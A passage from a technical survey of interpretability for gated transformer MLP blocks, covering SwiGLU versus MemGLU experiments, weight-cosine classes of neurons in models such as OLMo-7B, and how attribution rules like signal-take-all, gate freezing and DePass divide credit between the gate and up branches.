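The comparison of SwiGLU and MemGLU used models of 9 million parameters trained on 50 million tokens and models of 30 million parameters trained on 500 million tokens. Each size had three pairs of models, one SwiGLU and one MemGLU, and the two models in a pair had the same initial weights and saw the same data in the same order. At 9 million parameters, the average validation loss was 5.727 for SwiGLU and 5.720 for MemGLU, and MemGLU had the lower loss in all three pairs. At 30 million, the average was 3.554 for SwiGLU and 3.558 for MemGLU, and SwiGLU had the lower loss in all three. Both differences are close to 0.1%.

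The trained SwiGLU models nevertheless relied heavily on large gate values. In the 30-million-parameter models, only 5.0% of gate pre-activations were above 0.88, but these accounted for 55% of the product vector's energy (the sum of its squared entries). At 9 million parameters, 2.7% of pre-activations accounted for 49%. The MemGLU models had a similar share of pre-activations above 0.88, with 4.0% at 30 million parameters and 5.2% at 9 million, but these contributed only 9% and 12% of the energy.

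These energy shares also suggest that the up branch tended to be larger where the gate let more through, which is the opposite of a gate that shuts when z_u is large. At 9 million parameters, the wide-open gates held 34% of the energy of the gate values but 49% of the energy of the products. The two shares would have been equal if the size of z_u had been unrelated to the gate. The difference implies that z_u squared was on average about 1.9 times as large where the gate was wide open as elsewhere, with each entry weighted by its squared gate value. At 30 million parameters, the factor is about 1.2. But the figures pool all layers and neurons, and a few neurons with generally large values in both branches could produce the same pattern.

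Three edits tested this reliance directly, without retraining. Two of them, described earlier, capped or removed large gate values, and the third made them decay smoothly. All three left gate values unchanged up to z_g = 0.88 and altered those above it.

| Edit to gates with z_g above 0.88 | Rise in loss, 9M | Rise in loss, 30M |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the gate value at 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Let it decay smoothly towards zero | 0.09 | 0.30 |
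| Set it to zero | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Holding the value at 0.62 shows most clearly whether the size of an open gate matters. Every open gate stays open and every write keeps its sign, so the edit removes only the differences in size among wide-open gates. In the larger models this raised perplexity by about 13%. Later layers therefore depended on how large those gates were as well as whether they were open, and an attribution rule that treats the gate as an on-off switch would miss the effect of size. Setting the gates to zero raised the loss about eight times as much, so whether a neuron was open at all mattered more than how far it was open beyond 0.88.

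MemGLU models reached the same loss without this range of sizes, and their up branches did not visibly compensate. At 30 million parameters, their gate values were typically 24% smaller than SwiGLU's, their products 25% smaller, and the vectors the blocks added to the residual stream 20% smaller. What each branch does thus seems to depend on the activation function used in training, so anyone attributing an output has to measure it in the model they are studying.

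MemGLU also lacks SiLU's asymmetry. Pre-activations of −0.88 and 0.88 produce gate values of equal size and opposite sign. The previous section described SiLU's ability to keep a neuron quiet over half of the input space as the best formal argument for the usual account. MemGLU can silence a neuron when z_g is far from zero in either direction, yet the small models trained with it did as well as those trained with SwiGLU. At these sizes, therefore, the one-sided gate is unnecessary, as are the large positive values.

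### Smaller writes early in training

Another measurement of gated blocks is easy to misread because it uses the word "suppressor". In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the training of 270-million-parameter models with plain GELU MLPs. Comparisons between two projections, called queries and keys, determine which earlier tokens an attention layer reads from. In the upper half of these models, attention concentrated on a few tokens before the lower layers had learned stable features to compare. Slowing the learning of the upper query and key matrices early in training reduced final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30, averaged over three runs.

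Slowing the matrices gained almost nothing in Llama-style models, so Zhu and colleagues swapped components one at a time to find out why. In a matched comparison, slowing the matrices lowered perplexity by 0.59 with the plain GELU block, 0.11 with SwiGLU and 0.05 with GEGLU. When only the normalization was changed, the gain was still 0.52. They therefore called the gated block the largest suppressor, meaning that it does the most to suppress the training problem that the slowdown would otherwise have to fix.

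They traced this to the size of the vectors that upper-layer MLPs add to the residual stream. The measurements come from a single point, 3% of the way through training.

| MLP block | Hidden width | Typical size of upper-layer writes | Reduction against GELU, width 3,840 | Reduction against GELU, width 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 3,840 | 0.1205 | | |
| GELU | 2,560 | 0.0938 | 22.2% | |
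| SwiGLU | 2,560 | 0.0542 | 55.0% | 42.2% |
| GEGLU | 2,560 | 0.0573 | 52.4% | 38.9% |

The wider GELU block has the same number of parameters as the gated blocks. The narrower one has the same width as the gated blocks, and comparing it with them shows that having fewer neurons explains only part of the reduction. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest to the multiplication. They argue that the product becomes large only when a feature registers in both projections, and that few features do so early in training. This explanation treats the two branches alike, so a bilinear block would be a natural control.

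Their theory also suggests that the reduction does not require a gate to have learned anything. For random initial weights and independent branches, they calculate that a SwiGLU block writes about 0.216 times the energy of the wider GELU block, and a GEGLU block about 0.256 times. Taking square roots gives reductions in size of 54% and 49%, close to the measured 55.0% and 52.4%. The weights had already changed by the time of the measurement, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence. Even so, blocks whose gates select nothing should write vectors about this much smaller. The result is evidence about how multiplication affects training, but it does not show that a gate branch picks out features to suppress.

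### Why gated blocks train faster

The explanation by Lyu and colleagues mentioned earlier, that gated blocks improve the conditioning of training, also starts from random weights. For each pair of training inputs, it asks how similar the gradients are, that is, how similarly the two inputs would have the network change its weights. Call the dot product of these gradients K_ij for inputs i and j. When a network with one hidden layer gains a linear branch, its value becomes approximately

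K_ij × (x_i · x_j) / d

where d is the number of input dimensions. For an input paired with itself, the extra factor is close to 1 if the input has typical length. For two unrelated inputs it is close to 0. Multiplication by the linear branch thus preserves each input's own gradient strength and makes the gradients of different inputs less alike. If two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and gradients with a similarity of 0.8, the linear branch reduces the latter to 0.4.

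Gradient descent reduces some patterns of error much faster than others, and the slowest determine how long training takes. The condition number is the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest. For n random inputs, Lyu and colleagues show that it grows like n/d in a plain ReLU network and like n/d² in the gated version. The ungated network can have lower error at first because its fastest rate is higher, but the gated one overtakes it later. They observed this in small networks on artificial data and images of handwritten digits.

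Replacing the plain block with a gated one also lowered the measured condition number in GPT-2 and an image transformer, even though the derivation uses random weights and inputs, which are very different from those of a trained language model. In the derivation, the improvement comes from the linear branch, because the activated branch is the same in the plain and gated networks.

### Gating without forgetting

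The idea that gates suppress may come partly from models in which gates control memory. In some forms of attention, a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much stored information survives from one token to the next. The gate values multiply over time, so it is reasonable to describe such a gate as forgetting. If each gate keeps 90%, only about 12% of the information remains after 20 tokens.

In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) question whether gating in general needs this interpretation. They treat both attention and MLPs as memories that match an input against stored keys and retrieve the associated values. In an MLP, each neuron's input vector is a key and its output vector is a value. They observe that the gate in a SwiGLU block has no cumulative product, and conjecture that a similar gate without one might work as well in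 attention. They leave the conjecture untested, describe their text as closer to a blog post than a formal paper, and call for more research into why gating works.

They also reverse the usual terminology. In their equation, the side with the activation function measures how well the input matches a key, and the linear side is the gate that can "amplify or suppress" the response. The formula fits both readings equally well.

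The missing product over time is still a real difference. An MLP computes z_g at each position from that position's x and stores nothing between tokens. A gate that shuts a neuron on one token removes the neuron's write at that token, but it doesn't erase earlier writes or keep the neuron shut on the next token.

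## Reading the roles from a neuron's weights

Unlike measuring gate values, comparing a neuron's three weight vectors doesn't require running the model on text. Gerstner and Schütze compared them for every MLP neuron in 12 gated models, which took less than a minute per model on one graphics card. The comparison shows which branch, if either, reads the direction that the neuron writes.

### Three cosines and six classes

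The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A gated neuron has three such cosines:

- cos(w_up, w_down) compares what the up branch reads with what the neuron writes.
- cos(w_gate, w_down) does the same for the gate branch.
- cos(w_gate, w_up) compares the two readings with each other.

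Because of the sign symmetry described earlier, only the sign of the first cosine matters. Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. With this threshold, the first two cosines give six classes.

| | cos(w_gate, w_down) beyond ±0.5 | cos(w_gate, w_down) within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| cos(w_up, w_down) above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
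| cos(w_up, w_down) below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| cos(w_up, w_down) within ±0.5 | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of a direction it detects, and a depletion neuron adds the negative of that direction. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction that neither the gate nor the up-projection reads.

If the first two cosines are close to 1, 0 or −1, they determine the third. Otherwise the third may not match, and Gerstner and Schütze call the neuron atypical when it doesn't. For example, if the two reading vectors are perpendicular and w_down lies halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.71, so the neuron counts as enrichment even though its branches read different directions.

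### The "review" example

Gerstner and Schütze explain the classes with two directions in the residual stream, one representing "review" as the next token and the other representing the expectation that the next token is a verb. In a typical conditional enrichment neuron, the gate reads "verb expected", the up branch reads "review", and the neuron writes "review". In a conditional depletion neuron, the gate and up branch read the same directions as before, but the neuron writes the negative of "review". In a proportional change neuron, the gate reads "review", the up branch reads "verb expected", and the neuron writes "review".

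The table shows the results for SwiGLU neurons, assuming the two directions are perpendicular and all vectors have length 1. The first two columns show how strongly each direction is present in the input, where negative numbers mean evidence against it. The other columns show how much "review" each neuron adds to the residual stream.

| "Verb expected" | "Review" | Conditional enrichment | Conditional depletion | Proportional change |
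|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | −5.28 | 5.72 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | 5.28 | −0.28 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −11.43 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.81 | −2.86 |

When a verb is expected, the conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the residual stream's existing evidence for or against "review", and the conditional depletion neuron weakens it. Both neurons output almost nothing when the evidence against a verb is strong. When that evidence is weak, the gate value is slightly negative, so the enrichment neuron slightly weakens the existing evidence about "review" and the depletion neuron slightly strengthens it.

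These two classes fit the usual account, in which the gate tests a condition and the up branch supplies the content acted on. Proportional change neurons reverse these roles, with the gate reading the direction that the neuron writes and the up branch setting the amount and sign. In the third row, the gates of the two conditional neurons are closed, while the proportional change neuron makes the largest write in the table.

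Neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B is an example of proportional change. Its gate opens when the residual stream does not already point towards "when". If the stream also points towards time-related words, the up branch makes the neuron promote "when". If the stream points away from them, the neuron suppresses "when" further.

In the other three classes, the two branches don't have separate roles like this. In enrichment and depletion neurons, both branches read the direction that the neuron writes. In orthogonal output neurons, neither branch does, so the cosines are no basis for treating either branch's reading as the content.

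This difference affects attribution if a rule sends all the credit for the "review" logit through the up branch. For a conditional enrichment neuron, the credit reaches the earlier components that wrote "review". For a proportional change neuron, the credit goes to the components that signalled a verb, and the components that opened the gate by writing "review" get none.

Knowing which branch reads the content is not enough to tell which one filters on real text. If a verb is expected on most tokens and "review" is rarely present, the gate of the conditional enrichment neuron is usually open, so the up branch determines when the neuron writes.

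### How the neurons of 12 models divide

The models have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Gerstner and Schütze give full counts for OLMo-7B, shown here with the atypical neurons included in their classes.

| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
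| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

In this model, about 38% of neurons have weights that fit the usual account and 7% have weights that fit the reverse. For most of the others, the cosines are inconclusive.

The classes are unevenly distributed across layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons read a direction that they also write, but the share is about half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, a class that dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. The last layers have relatively few neurons that write what they read, and those are often proportional change or depletion neurons. The usual account seems to fit worst near the output, where a neuron's direct score is most informative because few later layers can use or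 alter what it writes.

The median of cos(w_up, w_down) follows the same trend, being positive in the early layers of every model and negative in the last ones. Individual models deviate in the details. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, then almost disappear until around layers 11 to 17, where they make up about 25% of each layer. OLMo-1B has many conditional depletion neurons in the middle layers, peaking at 17% in layer 9 of 16.

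Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons help the model recall facts by adding related concepts to what the stream already represents, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland". One neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Egypt" and promotes the ending "ian". They also suggest that depletion neurons in the last layers remove attributes that the model does not need for the next token. They did not test either idea by ablation.

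### Double checking

Gerstner and Schütze found that in several of the neurons they examined, both branches respond to the same concept through quite different vectors, which they call double checking. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1).

The next table compares a SwiGLU neuron that double-checks for the direction (1, 1) with one whose branches both read (1, 0).

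| Input x | Activation, gate reads (1, 0) and up branch reads (0, 1) | Activation, both read (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 3.52 |
| (2, −2) | −3.52 | 3.52 |
| (−2, 2) | −0.48 | 0.48 |

The double-checking neuron has a large positive activation only if both readings are positive, which holds for a quarter of all input directions instead of half. Gerstner and Schütze argue that this allows more precise detection and may explain why conditional classes are much more common than unconditional ones.

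A disagreement between the branches can also reverse the neuron's output instead of silencing it, as in the third row. A proportional change neuron in layer 25 of OLMo-7B seems to do this. Both branches respond to cities, and the neuron activates on "Paris". When the gate detects a city but the up branch does not, the neuron promotes related non-city readings, such as the French government.

The clearest case of double checking is neuron 4180 in layer 29, an orthogonal output neuron that promotes "there", most strongly after "here or". Its gate vector is closest to tokens such as "here" and "therein", and its up vector to "here" and "in", though the cosine between these two reading vectors is −0.03. In the two other main examples, a conditional enrichment neuron for "well" and a conditional depletion neuron for "these", the cosines are 0.48 and 0.50. The reading vectors in each of these neurons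 overlap considerably, at an angle of about 60 degrees, so it is less surprising that they respond to the same concept.

Across all 12 models, cos(w_gate, w_up) is close to zero for most neurons. Double checking would produce this result, but so would two branches that read unrelated things, like "review" and "verb expected". The cosines therefore don't show how common double checking is. Classifying neurons by cosine also overstates how many fit the usual account. For example, the neuron for "well" counts as conditional enrichment, even though its gate checks for the same concept as its up branch rather than a separate condition.

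### Removing a feature by suppression or depletion

Suppressing a neuron that would have added more "review" does not remove the "review" already in the residual stream. Removing it requires depletion, which a conditional depletion neuron performs when its gate opens. A feature can therefore shrink because a gate opened or persist because it stayed shut.

One OLMo-7B neuron illustrates depletion. Both of its branches respond to "YouTube", and its output vector lowers the logit of "YouTube" while promoting words such as "views" and "channels". Gerstner and Schütze describe their analysis of this neuron as quick and based mostly on its weights.

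Attribution gives the depleting neuron a large negative score for "YouTube", and ablating it would raise that logit. A suppressed neuron scores near zero, so it appears unimportant in a ranking by direct score, and setting its activation to zero changes almost nothing. Finding it requires comparing this input with one on which its gate is open.

Depletion can also come from neurons whose gates look shut. Suppose an earlier layer adds a small amount ε of a direction d to the input x of a gated neuron. To first order, the neuron's activation changes by

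ε × [g × (w_up·d) + SiLU′(z_g) × z_u × (w_gate·d)]

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. In a conditional enrichment neuron, w_up and w_down both point roughly along d, and w_gate is roughly perpendicular to it, so the first term dominates. If g is positive, the neuron amplifies the addition. If g is slightly negative, it writes a little of −d and cancels part of what the earlier layer added.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) measures this cancellation in several gated models. It groups neurons by whether the gate is open or closed and by whether they are strengthening (positive cos(w_up, w_down)) or weakening (negative). Strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the cancellation of the previous layer's write. The share can exceed 100% because strengthening neurons with open gates counteract the cancellation. Weakening neurons with open gates contributed less, although their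 weights suggest they would be the main source of depletion. They contributed more in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini than in the other models.

Each of these writes is limited in size, since g cannot fall below −0.28, but together they are substantial. An attribution that treats every closed gate as zero would miss most of the cancellation. Kong and colleagues also found a small group of neurons in which negative gate values are essential, which is a separate reason to keep those values.

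In a plain MLP, the change in activation depends only on the slope of the activation function, which is positive for most inputs. A plain neuron therefore usually needs opposed input and output vectors to cancel a direction. *Closed Gates Leak* finds that active neurons of this kind produce the cancellation in GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, two models with plain MLPs.

This may help explain why gated models have what Gerstner and Schütze call depletion neurons mostly in late layers, whereas, as they note, earlier work on GPT-2 found them mostly in early layers. If gated models can cancel directions with enriching neurons whose gates are closed, the early layers of both kinds of model may act more alike than their weights suggest.

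In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compare each neuron's output vector with its weights and with the gradient of its activation, averaged over text. A neuron is opposed if its output vector points against that gradient, so that it counteracts what activates it. In their 405-million-parameter models with plain GELU MLPs, 83% of neurons were opposed. In these and their smaller GELU models, the weights alone gave the same sign as the gradient for 96% to 99% of neurons. The two measures disagreed in the first layers of OLMo-1B, which is gated. The weights suggested amplification, while the gradients showed opposition.

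The result is compatible with early enrichment, because a neuron's average effect over text can differ from its effect on selected tokens. A conditional enrichment neuron may cancel a little of a direction on the many tokens where its gate is closed and add a lot of it on the few where the gate is open. The activation data from GLUScope are consistent with this explanation. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's cos(w_up, w_down) and how often its gate is open (positive), so the neurons whose weights look most enriching tend to have gates that open least often.

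### Thresholds, mixed vectors and real inputs

The threshold of 0.5 is a choice, and the classification of some case-study neurons depends on it. The enrichment example has cos(w_gate, w_down) = 0.505, so a threshold of 0.51 would make it a conditional enrichment neuron. The conditional depletion neuron for "these" has a cosine of −0.499, so a threshold of 0.49 would make it an unconditional depletion neuron.

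The threshold is also far above what chance would produce. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, in which two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 between w_up and w_down can still count as orthogonal output, although its vectors are clearly related. The neuron that lowers "YouTube" belongs to this class. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted the cosines of every neuron in a layer, they found no cluster at zero, and many orthogonal output neurons belonged to clusters centred above or below it. Few neurons came close to the clean cases, so most neurons that write what they read also add something related but new. The cosines are therefore more useful for attribution than the class names.

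A single vector can also represent several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate vector of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it into four parts, which respond to distinct concepts including time markers, negation and graphical interface programming. A language model then wrote 40 sentences meant to activate the neuron through each part, and 40 neutral sentences. For all four parts, the neuron's peak activations were higher on the sentences meant to activate it, but these parts were selected as examples of those that passed the test. For such a neuron, the label "verb expected" would describe the gate on only some inputs, and the cosine with w_down could be low even if one part matched w_down well.

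Finally, weights do not show how often each combination of gate and up signs occurs. In the "again" neuron described earlier, from the last layer of OLMo-7B, w_gate and w_up have a cosine of 0.72 with the signs that GLUScope uses for its vectors. If inputs pointed in random directions, the two readings would have the same sign about 75% of the time, making the neuron's activation positive. On 20 million tokens of real text, Gerstner and Schütze found a positive gate with a negative up branch in 67.7% of cases. Both readings were negative in 17.3%, and only this group contained the interpretable cases, in which "again" was a plausible next word. Activations in this group never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's extremes were 3.48 and −5.12. Neither the weights nor a list of the strongest activations would have shown what the neuron does in those cases.

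## Giving all the credit to one branch

The simplest way to split credit treats the gate value as a fixed multiplier and sends a neuron's whole score back through the up branch. In state A, where g is 1.76, z_u is 3 and λ is 0.5, the up branch gets 2.64 and the gate branch gets nothing. The rule is older than SwiGLU and comes from work on another kind of network, whose gates have a different shape.

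### The signal-take-all rule

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory as it goes. At each step, it computes a signal, usually with tanh, multiplies it by a sigmoid gate between 0 and 1, and adds the product to the memory. Other gates control how much of the old memory the network keeps and how much of the updated memory it outputs. Lyu and colleagues trace the early success of gating to LSTMs and treat gated linear units as a later instance of the same idea.

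LRP's existing rules covered weighted sums, so Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) added one for products in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. The new rule gives all of a product's relevance (LRP's word for credit) to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A gate of 0.1, for example, lets through a tenth of the signal, so the product is small and receives little relevance from the layers above. The gate's value therefore affects how much relevance the signal receives, even though the gate receives none.

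They applied the rule to an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The most relevant words for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", whereas a method based on squared gradients picked out "broken-down" and "lackadaisical". The relevance of a negation also depended on what followed. "Not" counted towards "very negative" before words such as "funny" and against it before words such as "horrible". They did not compare the rule with other ways of dividing a product in these results.

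### The rule and its rivals

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a later chapter by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), compares the rule, which it calls signal-take-all, with three others. The last column below shows each rule applied to state A, with the up branch as the signal.

| Rule | Gate's share | Credit in state A, gate and up branch |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | nothing | 0 and 2.64 |
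| Proportional | gate value divided by the sum of gate and signal | 0.98 and 1.66 |
| Absolute | the same, using sizes without signs | 0.98 and 1.66 |
| Half | one half | 1.32 and 1.32 |

In SwiGLU, the proportional and absolute rules can assign different credit to two neurons that compute the same thing. For example, multiplying w_up by 10 and dividing w_down by 10 doesn't change what the neuron computes, but it raises z_u in state A to 30 and lowers the gate's credit under either rule from 0.98 to 0.15. The rules don't have this problem in an LSTM, where tanh and the sigmoid keep both factors within fixed ranges. The half rule avoids it in SwiGLU, and the next section covers the case for that rule.

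Arras and colleagues compared the rules on tasks where the right answer is known. They trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers placed among irrelevant ones, using 50 networks per task, each with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. A good explanation should assign relevance only to the two numbers, in proportion to their values. In subtraction, the correlation between the second number's relevance and its value should be −1.

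| Rule | Addition: correlation with each number | Addition: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with each number | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.95% | 0.985, −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Half | 0.290, 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077, −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Absolute | 0.070, 0.124 | 18.0% | 0.012, −0.230 | 15.1% |
| Proportional | 0.008, 0.101 | 18.1% | 0.031, −0.084 | 15.0% |

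Gradient times input also passed both tests. Occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero, passed on addition but put only 25% of the relevance on the right numbers in subtraction. A companion paper by Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, suggests that this happened because the networks had never been trained on sequences with a number missing.

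The companion paper also reports a test on 1,849 film-review sentences. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much accuracy fell. On their scale, removing random words scores 0, and removing the words that most lower the predicted probability when occluded scores 100. Signal-take-all scored 97 and gradient times input 66. The proportional rule scored 15, the absolute rule −1 and the half rule −3, so the last two were no better than removing random words. Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, also gave LSTM gates no relevance, and the two best methods in their test on subject-verb agreement both used this rule.

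For standard LSTMs this is strong evidence, but the arithmetic tasks favour the rule. Their answers are linear in numbers that the one-cell networks have to pass through the signal. Arras and colleagues left out markers pointing to the relevant numbers because nobody knows how much relevance a marker should get. Such markers would probably have worked through a gate. Arras and colleagues also found that the rule did worse on networks with more memory cells, and suspected that the gates had begun to store the numbers.

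The chapter also describes a case in which the rule misses an important event. An agent moves along a line collecting coins, which earn a reward only if it has already picked up a moneybag. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the final reward. In the trained network, the moneybag opened the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance. The proportional and half rules both gave it some, though a little relevance got stuck in the gate at the first time step.

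### The nearest root

One of the two arguments Arras and colleagues give for the rule in the chapter is that designers meant gates to control the flow of information without being information themselves. This argument is weaker for SwiGLU, where the size of an open gate also matters and the gates of proportional change neurons read the same direction that those neurons write.

The other argument is mathematical. It models the relevance of an LSTM's gated product as

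R = c × sigmoid(z_g) × tanh(z_s)

where z_s is the signal's pre-activation and c is a constant chosen to match the relevance at the actual input. Deep Taylor decomposition, the framework behind the argument, looks for a nearby root, a point where this function is zero. Each branch's credit is then the function's slope at the root in that branch's direction, multiplied by how far that branch's value lies from the root.

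A sigmoid is never zero, so every root has z_s = 0. The nearest root keeps z_g at its actual value and changes only z_s. Because the gate's distance from this root is zero, the gate gets no credit and the signal gets all of it. The first-order term only approximates the true relevance because tanh flattens out, and at z_s = 2 it is about twice the true value. The two are equal when the signal is linear, as in the 2016 GLU, which also has a sigmoid gate.

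Applying the same expansion to SwiGLU goes beyond the chapter, which deals only with LSTMs, and gives a different result. A neuron's score is λ × SiLU(z_g) × z_u, which is zero when z_u = 0 but also when z_g = 0. State A lies at (2, 3), at a distance of 2 from the root (0, 3) and 3 from the root (2, 0). The nearer root is (0, 3), and since the slope of SiLU at zero is 1/2, the credits are

- gate branch: 0.5 × 1/2 × 3 × (2 − 0) = 1.50
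- up branch: 0.5 × SiLU(0) × (3 − 3) = 0

All the credit now goes to the gate. The first-order term accounts for 1.50 of the 2.64, which is the plain half of the neuron's score from the earlier derivation, and the other 1.14 is the tanh half. If z_g is 3 and z_u is 2 instead, the nearest root is (3, 0), and the up branch gets the entire score of 2.86.

| Neuron | Nearest root | Branch that gets the credit | Score |
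|---|---|---|---|
| A: z_g = 2, z_u = 3 | (0, 3) | gate | 2.64 |
| A with the values swapped | (3, 0) | up | 2.86 |
| B: z_g = −4, z_u = 3 | (−4, 0) | up | −0.11 |
| C: z_g = 2, z_u = 0.1 | (2, 0) | up | 0.09 |

For SwiGLU, under this argument, all the credit goes to whichever branch has its pre-activation closer to zero. The result also depends on the arbitrary scale of the up branch. Halving w_up and doubling w_down turns state A into z_u = 1.5 and λ = 1, with the same score of 2.64. The nearest root is now (2, 0), so the up branch gets all the credit, even though the model computes exactly the same function. Measuring distances in the input space, as |z_g| divided by the length of w_gate and |z_u| divided by the length of w_up, removes this dependence, but the branch that gets the credit can still change from one input to the next.

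The expansion around the root with z_u = 0 is exact because the score is linear in z_u, which is not a reason to choose that root for every input. Always choosing it means deciding in advance to hold the gate fixed, which is what the argument was supposed to justify. GEGLU has the same problem, since GELU is also zero at zero.

### Freezing the gate

Even without the nearest-root argument, up-only credit is convenient to compute. With g fixed at 1.76, the score in state A is 0.88 × z_u, which is linear in the block's input x. If the normalization scale is also fixed, x is a sum of the writes of earlier components, and each component's credit is 0.88 times what it adds to z_u. The credits add up exactly to the neuron's score, so conservation holds.

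In the next table, three earlier components together produce state A. The last column shows how far the score falls when one of them is removed and the gate is allowed to change in response.

| Component | Adds to z_g | Adds to z_u | Credit with the gate frozen | Fall in score on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Earlier neuron | 0 | 2.5 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Token embedding | 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

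The credits are right for the two components that act only through the up branch. The attention head, like the moneybag, gets nothing.

Freezing the gate also hides components that shut it. Suppose that in state B an attention head contributes −6 to z_g, lowering it from 2 to −4. Removing the head raises the score from −0.11 to 2.64, but the head gets zero credit when the gate is frozen. Crediting the gate branch instead would reveal little here, because there is only −0.11 to distribute. A conserving rule could show the head's effect only by assigning large shares of opposite sign.

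*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies gate freezing to whole models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The method runs the model normally but, when computing gradients, treats the output of SiLU, the attention patterns and the normalization scales as constants, so the only remaining path from input to output is linear. Unlike ordinary gradients, the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output vector when multiplied by the input embeddings, with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision.

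The matrices can also be interpreted. When Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest input directions of its matrices correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions to "most" and "one". Golden notes that the reconstruction holds only at the exact input used and fails even for very similar inputs. The matrices therefore cannot be used to predict what the model would do if the prompt changed, and such a change might open or shut gates.

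An exact reconstruction also doesn't show that the credit is in the right place, because other linear maps are just as exact. In state A, we could freeze z_u at 3 and the sigmoid factor of SiLU at 0.88, and leave z_g free. The score is then 1.32 × z_g, which is also 2.64. Under this map the attention head in the table gets all the credit, and the other two components get none. Golden describes this treatment for SiLU by itself, freezing the sigmoid and keeping the linear factor, but freezes the whole SiLU output in SwiGLU.

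*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) labels the SiLU value "activation" and z_u "content". These labels make up-only credit look natural, but they are no more evidence for it than the names "gate" and "up" are. The removal tests discussed later examine whether up-only credit nevertheless ranks components well.

### DePass and fixed activations

A method can freeze a neuron's activation without sending all the credit through the up branch. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream into components, for instance one per input token, and carries them forward through the layers while keeping attention patterns and neuron activations at their values from the normal run. At each neuron, it divides the whole write among the components. It takes the dot product of each component with the neuron's input vector, then uses a softmax to turn the dot products into positive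 shares that add up to 1.

The published equations describe a plain MLP, with one input vector per neuron, but the experiments use Llama and Qwen models, whose MLPs are gated. The equations don't specify whether w_gate or w_up should supply the readings, and the choice matters. For the three components in the previous table, using each vector in turn gives these credits:

| Component | Readings from w_gate | Readings from w_up |
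|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| Earlier neuron | 0.28 | 2.17 |
| Token embedding | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Both columns add up to 2.64, but a different component ranks first in each. Anyone using DePass on a gated model therefore has to check the code to see which vector DePass uses. The softmax also gives every component a positive share, so a component that reduces the neuron's activation still gets some credit for it.

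Hong and colleagues call the softmax a heuristic and defend it with an experiment. They ranked the tokens of factual prompts by their credit in Llama 2 7B Chat and removed the top 10%. The probability of the correct answer changed by 81% on average with the softmax, but by only 59% when they split each activation linearly. The way a method divides a fixed activation therefore considerably affects its faithfulness.

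Another test added a false statement to each prompt, which cut the same model's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 58% to 10%. Masking the tokens to which DePass traced an "untruthful" signal raised accuracy to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that masked the same number of tokens. DePass did better in most such comparisons, but the earlier method did better with both smaller Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with misleading answers. DePass was also faster than ablation, taking 7 seconds to score the neurons in one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, while ablating them took 321.

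These tests evaluate the complete method, so they cannot show which branch deserves the credit. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that, because DePass fixes the attention patterns, it traces what attention moves between tokens but cannot explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Similarly, freezing the gate in the MLP leaves the gate's own values unexplained.

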